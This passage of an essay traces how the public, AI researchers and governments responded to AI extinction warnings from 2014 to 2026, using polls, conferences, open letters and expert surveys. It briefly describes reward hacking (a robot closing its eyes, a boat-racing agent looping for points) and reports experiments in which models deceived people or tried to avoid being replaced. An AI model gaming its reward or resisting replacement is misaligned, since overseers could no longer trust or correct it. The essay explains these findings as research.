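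### How the wording changes the answer

In early April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Some people objected that two earlier questions in the survey had put respondents in a fearful mood. One asked about AI overtaking human intelligence, and the other asked about a proposed pause in AI development and quoted an open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity".

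YouGov responded to the criticism by running a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens a few days later. It dropped the question about AI overtaking humans, moved the question about the pause to the end, listed eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which one in ten did. Again, 46% were at least somewhat concerned.

AI ranked fifth of the nine threats in the poll, with 46% of Americans concerned that it could end humanity. Two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same share about a world war, followed by 53% for a pandemic and 52% for climate change. The lowest-ranked threat was an alien invasion, but 25% were still at least "somewhat concerned" about it, which suggests that people will give a pollster that answer without meaning much by it. The responses to a more general question also suggest this. Before naming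 any cause, YouGov asked about the end of the human race, and only 43% were concerned, fewer than were concerned about AI alone. YouGov's explanation is that people are readier to report concern when asked about a specific cause.

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, thought the word "concerned" was the problem, because a respondent might use it to mean that extinction was probable, that it would be terrible, or that the thought of it kept them awake. In the same month it surveyed 2,444 adults online, asking about likelihood and everyday worry separately, and weighted the answers to match the American population. The two organisations' results were very different.

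| What Americans told pollsters in April 2023 | Share |
| --- | --- |
| They are very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to end the human race, with no time limit (YouGov) | 44% |
| In daily life they worry a fair amount or more about AI's negative effects of any kind (Rethink Priorities) | 28% |
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years (Rethink Priorities) | 22% |
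| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years (Rethink Priorities) | 9% |
| Of several possible causes of extinction, AI is the likeliest (Rethink Priorities) | 4% |

Nuclear war was the most likely cause according to 42% of respondents, and even a pandemic, the second least popular choice, was chosen twice as often as AI. In 2023, someone could cite the first row of the table as evidence that the public took existential risk from AI seriously, or the last row as evidence that it didn't, and be quoting a competent poll either way. Much the same probably applies to Monmouth's 44% in 2015, since "worried" is as vague as "concerned" and the question set no time limit.

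Answers on whether AI will do more good or harm are no more stable. Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good than harm and 31% more harm than good, whereas only 9% of Monmouth's sample had expected more good three months earlier. Rethink Priorities was not sure why, but suspected that Monmouth's description of computers "being able to think for themselves" made people imagine hostile machines. Polls also differ on which age groups worry most. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, worry was highest among people aged 55 and over (61%) and lowest among those under 35 (46%). In YouGov's poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Monmouth telephoned people and YouGov uses an online panel, which may explain part of the difference, but many respondents had probably not thought about the matter before they were asked.

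Even these loose measurements show that the public did not simply laugh off the warnings. In April 2015 only 27% of Americans were not at all worried, and some of them may not have found the subject ridiculous. People might hide a belief that they expect others to mock, so Rethink Priorities also asked respondents to estimate how many other Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, while 9% held the view themselves. The small gap may mean that a few people kept quiet for fear of seeming unhinged, or only that people are bad at guessing.

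Polls give little support to the idea that the warnings set off a panic. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, 16% were very worried, and a third had heard nothing about recent AI developments. Eight years later, with ChatGPT in the news, 72% still worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. The 2015 poll does not show how the public regarded AI safety as a field, because Monmouth asked whether people feared AI but not whether anyone should study the problem or fund the research.

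### Worry since 2023 and the Coxon resignation

Public worry about AI fell and then rose again after ChatGPT's release. On YouGov's question about the end of the human race, concern fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November, according to YouGov (2023), and to 36% at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. It was 37% in March 2025 and back to 43% by June, according to YouGov (2025). Public concern can therefore fade within two years, even while the technology keeps improving. Any extra worry caused by the 2014 warnings may have faded in the same way long before Monmouth's next poll.

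Poll answers remained rather confused. Android Central (2025) ran a headline saying that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, and reported that 61% of respondents to an October 2025 poll also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Both views could be true, since a fairly stupid system could do terrible damage, but they don't fit Bostrom's argument that the danger comes from AI much more capable than people.

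Americans also gave the danger low priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June 2026, 27% thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction, yet only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. But Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) described a long rise in concern. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in August half of Americans were worried about AI and 30% were angry about it, up from 19% in late 2024.

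On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic in a series of posts on X (formerly Twitter) that were as dramatic as any warning of 2014. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his charge that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and his concern about systems that would improve themselves until they could "hack anything". The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the views at 169 million within five days, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI. View counts don't show how many people saw the posts or were persuaded by them, but the audience was remarkably large for a man hardly anyone had heard of. Hawking's warning also drew new attention, in the entertainment site Bored Panda's *Stephen Hawking’s 2014 Warning About AI Resurfaces*.

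Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributed the wide reach of Coxon's announcement to its timing. Lambert saw it as a fairly ordinary resignation over safety, but thought the public had become more receptive than it was to earlier warnings. Over the course of 2026, an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, along with an AI breakthrough in mathematics, had persuaded outsiders that AI mattered. Another possible explanation is that Coxon was easier to believe than Hawking or Musk because Coxon was an insider. Leike was also an insider and drew a small fraction of the attention, which favours Lambert's explanation. If Lambert is right, the fame of the 2014 speakers may have made up for an audience that was not yet ready.

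Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Two weeks later, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

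These figures are much higher than Monmouth's 44%, but each poll worded its question differently, and respondents can easily agree that a risk is "moderate". Coxon was also not alone in sounding the alarm, since Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk had all called for slower development by the time Public First began its interviews. The closest available before-and-after comparison is a question Quinnipiac asked twice, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans expected more harm in March. The share was 53% at the end of September, so it had not risen after one of the most widely seen warnings ever made about AI.

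Political division may have grown, though. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

The September polls also covered whether people believed the speakers, which Monmouth had not asked in 2015. The Express Tribune reported that about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26% thought they were advertising their products. Yet 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people evidently accepted the warning as sincere without trusting those who gave it. In addition, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. When asked which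 concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves, the danger that Bostrom, Hawking and Coxon had described.

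## What AI researchers and governments said in reply

In 2015, AI safety most needed the respect of the researchers who would have to do the work and the officials who might fund it or regulate AI. Opinion polls miss both groups, but members of each responded publicly to the warnings.

Scott Alexander's May 2015 Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* describes how the usual objection to worrying about AI had changed. When Alexander took up the subject around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone "besides random Internet crackpots" believed it. After Gates, Hawking and Musk had spoken, people told him instead that a few academics and businesspeople might worry, but real experts never did. If this one sympathiser's recollection is accurate, the warnings made the subject somewhat more respectable to educated outsiders, and the argument moved on to what AI researchers thought.

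### Demons, hype and overpopulation on Mars

An early complaint, made in Vice's *Elon Musk Calling Artificial Intelligence a ‘Demon’ Could Actually Hurt Research* soon after Musk's 2014 remark at MIT, was that the warnings would bring on another AI winter. Like Lanier, the article warns about the effects of overselling AI, and it argues that talk of demons oversold a technology whose robots could barely pick up a ball. It quotes Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory: "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades." But LeCun posted that in 2013, before any of the famous warnings, so he must have been referring to other hype.

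Selmer Bringsjord, who directed an AI laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, told Vice that Musk seemed to fear something like the arrival of aliens. He wanted less talk of oversight committees and more money for engineers, particularly for formal verification, which uses mathematics to check a program for faults. So although Bringsjord disliked Musk's picture of the danger, he was also proposing to fund safety research.

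Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted reply of the period. Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) linked to the original interview on 27 February 2015, and Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* quotes him. Ng said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said such AI might appear in hundreds or thousands of years, but was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that". He used the comparison for years. At a San Francisco conference in March 2016, he added that he had no objection to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one (Fortune, 2016). By March 2017, he was also complaining that talk of evil AI whitewashed a more serious problem, job losses (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

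The Mars comparison contains two claims: that dangerous AI is distant, and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, as MIRI did when it argued that the problem might need decades of preparation. Stuart Russell questioned the first as well. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford confidently ruled out extracting energy from atoms, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. This anecdote is a reason not to count on experts to see dangerous AI coming, though it can't show that AI will arrive suddenly. There is a smaller example from AI. According to Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, LeCun said that a machine able to beat professionals at the board game Go was unlikely to exist, two weeks before DeepMind,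 Google's AI laboratory in London, unveiled one in January 2016.

Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, was harsher about Musk personally. "Elon Musk is irresponsible, disingenuous," he told Carmichael in *Why the Artificial Intelligence Community Doesn't Like Elon Musk*, adding that he had never heard anyone in the field speak well of Musk on the subject. He was exasperated that Musk, who was building self-driving cars, used religious imagery to attack the research behind them. He also thought the warnings distracted people from AI's effects on jobs and privacy. In July 2017, after Musk told American state governors that AI threatened human existence, Etzioni repeated the point in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, this time naming jobs and weapons. In 2016 he had surveyed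 AI experts to show that superintelligence was far off, and MIT Technology Review had published a rebuttal, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

News coverage doesn't show that the warnings crowded out concern about jobs. In The New York Times, worry about AI's effect on work rose sharply in the same years as worry about losing control of AI, and by 2017 automation was the largest topic in ordinary users' tweets about AI. Concern about privacy may have been crowded out, but Etzioni offered no evidence that it was.

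Etzioni, though contemptuous of Musk, told Carmichael that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years. He also said he admired Bostrom for building a serious research centre, though he disagreed with many of Bostrom's conclusions. LeCun likewise disagreed with Musk but took the subject seriously. Metz relates that LeCun was among the Facebook staff who dined with Musk at Mark Zuckerberg's house on 19 November 2014 and failed to talk him out of his fears. The two stayed in contact, and a few weeks later Musk telephoned LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. LeCun defended Musk slightly in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), where he called the comparison with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". In remarks reproduced by Slate Star Codex,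 he said that people should think about an AI uprising and design precautions even if it was very unlikely and very distant. His model was the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s, which predated the wide use of genetic engineering.

Other specialists were also irritated by the warnings but partly agreed with them. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, called Musk's 2017 speech alarmist in Discover, but said he was calm partly because a "healthy research community" was already working on the existential threat. That community was tiny in 2014, so if the warnings helped it grow, Walsh's confidence was partly a result of the alarm he was criticising. He agreed with Musk that governments should start regulating AI, but he meant the "stupid AI" of the day, with its biased algorithms and its use in weapons. The author Martin Ford thought Musk's concern was legitimate but at least 30 to 50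 years early, and feared that restrictions would make the United States lose its lead over China.

Bostrom thought the alarm had a limited use. He told Carmichael that someone has to identify a problem so that money and talent go into it, but beyond that "the alarm is counterproductive", because AI researchers would ultimately have to put any safety techniques into practice and nobody should alienate them. He was kinder about Musk than Etzioni was, because Musk had also paid for research.

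### The Luddite award and the missing winter

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think-tank that favours faster technological change, gives an annual "Luddite" award for opposition to innovation, named after the English workers who smashed mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century. On 21 December 2015, ITIF (2015) put "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse among ten nominees, alongside campaigners against killer robots and states that had banned red-light cameras. The alarmists won with 27% after a month of public voting. ACM Ubiquity's blog post *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* says the prize "was dumb when it started" and that the previous winners were American states that had stopped Musk's company, Tesla, from selling cars directly to customers.

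The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded in ITIF (2016) that Musk and Hawking were pioneers and not personally Luddites, and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI as Musk, including in making it safe. But he objected that doomsday scenarios spook the public and policymakers, which was "likely to erode support for more research, development, and adoption". He said remarks such as the one about the demon take "us two steps back".

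Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied to the nominations three days later on FLI's website, in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They pointed out that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had also worried about superhuman machines, and that "luddite" had lost its meaning if it applied to Turing, Gates and Musk. They wanted to keep AI research going, and argued that an accident that damaged public confidence could slow it far more than a debate would. They noted that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years in which the debate intensified. They also accused Atkinson of suggesting that researchers should hide potential risks to humanity rather than endanger their funding.

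Vice and ITIF both predicted that AI would lose support. Vice expected inflated expectations to lead to disappointment and then a loss of funding, while ITIF expected frightened politicians and citizens to withdraw their support directly. Neither prediction came true. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) put worldwide corporate investment in AI at about $252 billion in 2024, more than thirteen times the figure for 2014. Metz reported that by 2018 China was prepared to spend billions to lead the world in AI, and the Pentagon was courting the technology industry.

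The warnings might still have reduced investment in AI by an amount nobody can now detect, since the boom had other causes. But investment rose thirteenfold, so the predicted AI winter did not happen. The mechanism Vice described also got a fair test. Its writer asked what would happen to the field if Musk failed to deliver the fully self-driving car he had promised within five years. Tesla had no such car on sale in 2019, and investors kept funding AI.

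### Three days behind closed doors

FLI approached AI researchers very differently from Musk. From 2 to 5 January 2015, it held a conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to Popular Science, FLI had been planning the meeting for at least six months. Preparations therefore began before Musk's tweet about nuclear weapons, his demon remark and Hawking's BBC interview, so those warnings can't have prompted the conference, though they may have made people more willing to attend.

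Estimates of attendance at the Puerto Rico conference range from about 70 to about 80. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, Horvitz of Microsoft, and Russell. Tom Dietterich, the president of the main American association of AI researchers, took part in a panel, as did Google's general counsel. Economists, law professors and philosophers also attended, along with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy. Someone had advised Tegmark to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. "These are not people who are usually in the same room," he told Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*.

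The programme built up gradually to the most contentious subject. Saturday covered overview talks and the labour market, and Sunday morning's sessions were about whether and when anyone would build human-level AI. Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke late on Sunday afternoon, after two long breaks on the beach, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Tegmark said that by then people were ready to listen to each other.

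FLI invited no journalists, and attendees agreed not to share anyone's remarks without permission. It announced the event only after it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a forum post. Some speakers later released their slides, which include statements as stark as Musk's. Slate Star Codex reports that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), told the conference that human-level AIs "will not be under our control". But Sutton was speaking to colleagues who knew his work, and he did not use Musk's demon imagery.

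### A letter without the word "risk"

The conference led to an open letter, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 initial signers and described them as AI scientists and AI safety researchers, although Hawking and Musk were among them. The letter's text, in FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), opens with the successes of AI, such as speech recognition and machine translation. It calls the potential benefits huge and says that eradicating disease and poverty is "not unfathomable". The signers recommend research to ensure that increasingly capable systems are robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

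That clause states Bostrom's problem of badly specified goals without mentioning catastrophe. The letter does not contain the words "extinction", "superintelligence", "danger" or "risk", and its most ominous phrase is "potential pitfalls". Hawking and his co-authors had also promised an end to disease and poverty the previous May, but they had added that creating AI might be the last event in human history. The letter instead goes directly from the benefits to a list of disciplines that could contribute, including economics, law and computer security. A longer document attached to it did cover superintelligence, as one research topic among many.

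Reporters wrote about an existential threat anyway. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), in Malaysia's The Star, said the signers feared AI "might present a real threat to humanity". Selman, who had contributed to the letter, told Popular Science that it was partly meant to calm the hysteria in the press. He said one could worry about superintelligence, but it was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that journalists had focused almost exclusively on superintelligence.

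FLI was partly responsible for this result. Hawking and Musk had signed the letter, which helped get it into newspapers, and reporters naturally repeated what the two men had already said about AI. Within days Musk announced a $10 million donation for the research that the letter recommended, and in the accompanying video he talked about scenarios where civilisation does not recover. Popular Science's writer had assured readers that the letter was bloodless, then added an update admitting that he had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

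The open letter's mild wording won support among researchers. Etzioni and Norvig signed it, as did LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known pioneers of deep learning. Ng is not on FLI's list of prominent signers. Bengio, Etzioni, Hinton and LeCun apparently signed without having been to Puerto Rico, since they have no entries among the participants' biographies in FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015). The American AI association printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* in its magazine, with an editor's note that nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter, including many of the association's Fellows. The total eventually passed 11,000.

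In *2015*, FLI's review of its year, Conn (2015) says that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference, and that essentially everyone there had signed the letter by the end. But signing committed people to very little. Horvitz signed in the same month that he played down the dangers of AI, though he had once told American public radio that even a small chance of such outcomes justified some effort. Selman, Walsh, LeCun and Etzioni also signed, though they all disliked the alarm or thought the danger remote. A commenter on *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a 2016 forum thread, noted that LeCun and Bengio thought advanced AI far from imminent but approved of people working on long-term safety, whereas Ng thought any forecast beyond five years useless. The letter is therefore not proof that AI researchers accepted the extinction argument in 2015.

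AI researchers had accepted that research into AI risk was respectable. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, summarised the consensus as "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". She relied on Alexander's post, which argued that sceptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic or ban anything. This summary probably understates their disagreement. Alexander noted that they still disagreed about whether AI might improve so abruptly that preparations had to be made beforehand, and he thought few researchers had grasped that possibility.

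It is harder to tell whether the warnings helped or hindered this acceptance. The 2009 Asilomar meeting had ended in scepticism, and Khatchadourian attributes the change of mood by 2015 largely to deep learning. In October 2014, the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that computers would need at least twenty more years to describe an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Surprises like this made researchers less certain about which advances were far away, whatever they thought of Musk.

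The researchers' behaviour shows signs of both help and harm. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, Russell reported that senior people who had never shown concern in public were telling him privately that the field should take the issue very seriously. Their public silence suggests that speaking up still seemed risky. Khatchadourian found that it was hard to take a public position in the middle of the debate, and blamed a polarised atmosphere that Bostrom's book had helped to create. On the other hand, researchers applied for the money Musk offered, nearly 300 times in the first round according to Conn. In spring 2018 Allan Dafoe, who worked on AI governance at Bostrom's institute, told Metz that people could now discuss AI's risks "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". But Etzioni said that same spring that worrying about superintelligence was still "very much a fringe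 argument" among AI scientists.

### Accidents in place of apocalypse

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which took the letter's restraint much further. Two of the six, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico. The paper was about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of real AI systems. Its running example was a cleaning robot.

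They described five problems:

1. **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going through it is the fastest way to clean.
2. **Reward hacking.** If the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes.
3. **Scalable oversight.** Its owner can't inspect every action, so it must learn what counts as good work from occasional feedback.
4. **Safe exploration.** It should try new mopping techniques, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
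5. **Distributional shift.** What it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, and it needs to notice that its surroundings have changed.

The first two apply Bostrom's argument to a living room. The vase is a variable the designer left out of the goal, like oxygen in Russell's example.

Amodei and his co-authors changed the language deliberately. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges the public discussion of superintelligent agents with the wrong objective, but says that accidents can be discussed productively without such extreme scenarios. It adds that invoking them can lead to speculation that lacks precision, as critics had complained. The paper instead describes practical problems in current machine learning, which a graduate student could study with an ordinary computer. This answered Ng, who had said he didn't know how to work productively on the subject.

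A real case soon appeared when OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. Metz describes how the system collected points by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. By 2018, both OpenAI and DeepMind had research groups whose work included AI safety.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is evidence both for and against the warnings. It carefully avoids apocalyptic talk, evidently in the belief that such talk was a handicap with machine-learning researchers. But a reader in 2016 who had never heard of Bostrom or Musk might have taken its five problems for routine engineering and missed why anyone thought they were urgent.

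### The reports of 2016 and 2018

FLI and its allies also had access to officials. According to Conn, Russell, Bostrom and others spoke to an audience that included many British members of parliament at an FLI and CSER event in Westminster in September 2015, and Tegmark and Bostrom spoke at the United Nations the next month. But three early official reports show that governments adopted little of the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

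*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House released in October 2016, describes the possibility that superintelligent machines might escape human control and even cause human extinction, and notes that influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to this fear. It agrees with the experts consulted for the report that AI with general human abilities was at least decades away, and concludes that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It argues that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on present ones, such as security and privacy, and to invest in longer-term research. It also recommends that officials monitor progress towards important milestones in AI.

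The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* the same month. The committee thought it too soon for sector-wide regulation, but recommended a standing commission to examine the social, ethical and legal questions. The report focused on verifying that systems work as intended, and on opaque decisions, bias, privacy and liability. A House of Lords committee was blunter in its April 2018 report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, which said that many hopes and fears about AI were out of step with reality, and that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

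The White House report partly supports Galanos's view that the famous commentators influenced policy documents. Officials felt obliged to discuss the fears of industry leaders in it, though mainly to set them aside. The commentators influenced which questions officials mentioned far more than what officials decided to do. Galanos recommends bringing more AI experts into policymaking. The evidence from 2015 suggests that this would hardly have strengthened the case for acting on existential risk, because most of the prominent experts considered that risk remote.

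The White House advised starting with present problems and funding longer-term research, an approach close to that of FLI's letter and *Concrete Problems*. Even if the warnings harmed AI safety's standing with governments in these years, officials still took its more modest proposals seriously.

### Five researchers a decade later

Hinton has moved the furthest, although he was already gloomy about control. When Khatchadourian met him at a Royal Society meeting in London in 2015, Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070". Asked whether people could control it, he compared this to a child controlling its parents. He said biological hardwiring can let a baby control its mother, but there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

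In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and told The New York Times that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away. Large language models had persuaded him that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence, partly because many copies of a model can pool what each has learned. He still thought such machines would be difficult to control, and at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 he returned to the example of a baby and its mother, proposing that developers try to give AI something like a maternal instinct.

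Bengio's views changed in a similar way. In 2015 LeCun quoted him as writing that there was "quite a bit of time", but ChatGPT led him to believe that there might not be. He told ACM ByteCast that he now studied the gap between deep learning and human intelligence to understand what could go wrong with AI. He also worries about the people who control it. Futurism's *Intelligence gives power. So who's going to control that power?* reports an interview in which he warned that a "fringe" in the technology elite wants AI to replace humanity. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. He pointed to experiments in which existing models had deceived people or tried to avoid being replaced.

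In 2025, both men signed another statement from the Future of Life Institute, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The letter they signed ten years earlier did not contain the word "superintelligence". To explain the change, they cite what AI systems could do from late 2022 onwards, not anything that Hawking or Musk said. The warnings may have made the idea familiar, but they did not win over two of the researchers whose support has since mattered most to AI safety.

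LeCun is still a sceptic, but his reasons are now more technical. He argues that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence because they do not understand the physical world and can't plan. He also argues that engineers can build guardrails into the objectives of the systems that eventually reach it. At the end of 2025 he left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to found a company that takes a different approach, building systems that learn models of how the world behaves. Etzioni told The New York Times in 2023 that "hypothetical" was too polite a word for talk of existential risk. The following year he started a non-profit to detect political deepfakes, the kind of present-day harm he had always thought more important.

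Ng's view of the danger has hardly changed, but he has come to explain the warnings differently. In 2017 he said that fear of evil AI distracted people from job losses. In 2023 he accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to bring about regulation that would burden their open-source competitors. In 2025 he still called it ridiculous to think that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity.

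## Surveys of AI researchers

Most of the researchers who publicly answered Hawking and Musk were well known, and colleagues who kept quiet may have thought differently. Surveys reach some of those colleagues, but no sizeable survey measured researchers' opinions in 2014 or 2015, when the warnings were made. The last one before the warnings closed in 2013, and the next opened in March 2016.

### Opinion before the warnings

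Some computer scientists worried about AI long before 2014. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI pioneer Donald Michie reported in 1973. About half of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

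Müller and Bostrom's survey comes closest to a baseline. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied. Two of the groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped organise or host, including meetings on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build systems with broad rather than specialised abilities.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
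| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 18% |

The 18% is the average probability that respondents gave to a catastrophe, assuming that machines will some day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. It is not the share of experts who expected one. A few people who gave very high probabilities can raise such an average a lot. The average also depends heavily on who replied. Weighted by number of replies, the two conference groups, which supplied two-thirds of the answers, averaged about 22%, while the two more technical groups averaged about 7%.

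The invitation to Müller and Bostrom's survey said that Bostrom would use the results in *Superintelligence*, which may have discouraged sceptics from replying. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Those answers gave no sign that sceptics had stayed away, but three are too few to be strong evidence.

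### Etzioni's poll of 2016

Oren Etzioni, who thought Musk irresponsible, suspected that Müller and Bostrom had asked too many enthusiasts. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers with long records of achievement. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results under a headline that said experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

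Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not asked respondents whether superintelligence was a threat. He had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that people who expected superintelligence later than that were not worried about it, but Russell expected it later and was worried. They added that the same reasoning would let people ignore climate change, and that the same figures could have supported the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Müller and Bostrom did ask about harm, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad.

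In his reply of 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that claims about risk should rest on data, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and left the remaining differences for time to settle. He did not defend the inference that superintelligence poses little risk because it is far off, which is a bad inference. The expected date does affect how urgent the research is, however, and a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2100 could reasonably want other work done first.

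Etzioni was right to be suspicious of the earlier sample. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, put Müller and Bostrom's question about timing to 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. The median AI expert gave machines a 50% chance of doing most human jobs by 2061, compared with 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's full sample. The median answer among the 548 readers of a news website who took Walsh's survey was 2039, so Müller and Bostrom's respondents answered more like interested lay people than like typical AI researchers.

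### The same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) avoided surveying mainly enthusiasts by inviting everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. Some respondents read Russell's argument about badly specified goals. He had written it for the Edge.org discussion that followed Musk's and Hawking's warnings, but its language was much drier than theirs, and it began by setting aside "spooky emergent consciousness".

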